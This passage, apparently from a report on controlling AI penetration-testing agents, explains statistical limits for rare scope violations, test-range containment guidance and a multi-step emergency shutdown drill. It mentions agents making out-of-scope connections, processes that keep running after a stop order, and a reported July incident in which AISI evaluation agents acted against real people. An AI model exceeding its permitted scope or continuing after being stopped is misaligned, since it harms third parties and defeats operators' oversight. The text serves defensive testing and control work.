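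In the fixed-tool-set runs, the agent should make no unmatched connections. Even one means that a tool can do something its wrapper doesn't check, and the operator should find the cause before running more tests.

Some violations leave no unmatched connection. The operator still needs the account comparison to find forbidden changes made through allowed calls, and the decoys' own logs to find connections from 192.0.2.17 that never cross the gateway.

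### What a run of clean results can establish

Suppose the chosen arrangement completes 300 runs with no violation. The true rate could still be about 1%. If each run has a chance p of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3/n.

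At a 1% rate, a company that ran 200 tests a year would expect violations in two of them, and the chance of at least one would be 87%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, which few operators can afford.

The calculation also assumes that all 300 runs are independent, which is optimistic. If they are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, they provide strong evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about the next client's network. Treating each task as a single observation gives n = 30 and an upper limit of 9.5%. Adding new tasks therefore helps more than repeating old ones. For the same reason, Caldwell and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, not individual runs.

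The formula also applies to ScopeBench's judge. The expert found no missed violations among 50 cleared runs, but the miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%. At that rate, about 50 of the 882 runs that the judge cleared would contain undetected violations.

A record of test runs with no out-of-scope connections applies only to the configuration tested. A new model version, a new tool or a change to the instructions can alter the rate of such connections, so the operator has to start counting again after each change. If only instructions keep the agent in scope, this record is the operator's only evidence that it will stay there. With a fixed tool set, the operator has another reason to expect no out-of-scope connections from the agent's machine, because every call has to pass a target check. The test runs then serve mainly to find mistakes in the checks.

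### The test environment and the shutdown drill

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance covers tests in which an agent has code execution, credentials or network access, or in which the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The instructions-only runs in the four-way comparison have no other scope control, so the range itself has to contain the agent.

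The directorate recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. On the range, each login could expire at the end of its run. This would also make the runs more independent, because a login that the agent saved in one run wouldn't work in the next. The guidance doesn't cover production environments, so it applies to the comparison on the range. For a live client test, the directorate's earlier advice on adopting agents applies instead.

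The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar changes after its agents acted against real people in July. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs its tests. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluations.

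The Australian guidance also tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures. A stop button in the harness may only prevent the model from choosing its next action, so scans, background jobs and programs on other machines can keep running. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the link between an agent and the computers running its model.

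Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee gives the agent several harmless simulated changes to make, withdraws its permission halfway through, and then checks independently whether anything continued. A penetration-testing version could start while the agent has a port scan, a background exploit, an open session on 192.0.2.17 and a program looping through invoices. The operator then does the following:

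1. Cut the link between the harness and the model.
2. Block the agent's traffic at the gateway and close existing connections.
3. Stop every job that the wrappers or the shell started.
4. Revoke the agent's logins and end its sessions on other machines.
5. Check the gateway, the decoys and the target machines for later activity.

Pressing the harness's stop button by itself is also worth doing once, to see what keeps running. Suppose the harness displays "stopped" three seconds after the order, but a decoy records scan traffic for another four minutes because the scanner was a separate process, so the real stopping time is about four minutes. Blocking the gateway would have stopped that traffic sooner, but it wouldn't have stopped a program running on 192.0.2.17. On a client's network, someone with access to that machine has to be available throughout the test.

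The drill should cover each arrangement, because an agent with a shell can start background programs that aren't in the wrappers' list of jobs. If the operator plans to use several agents at once, they should all be running during the drill. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends this because tests of single agents can miss what a group does together. For example, one agent might pick up a job that another had started.

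The controls need checking before a restart, because a shutdown can leave a firewall rule or a recorder switched off. The US guidance, as The Vanguard USA reports it, tells operators to confirm that monitoring, logging, the list of permitted destinations and the shutdown mechanism work before any agent runs again. On the range, the operator can do this in a few minutes by sending one forbidden request through a wrapper and another from the shell, then checking that each appears in the right log.
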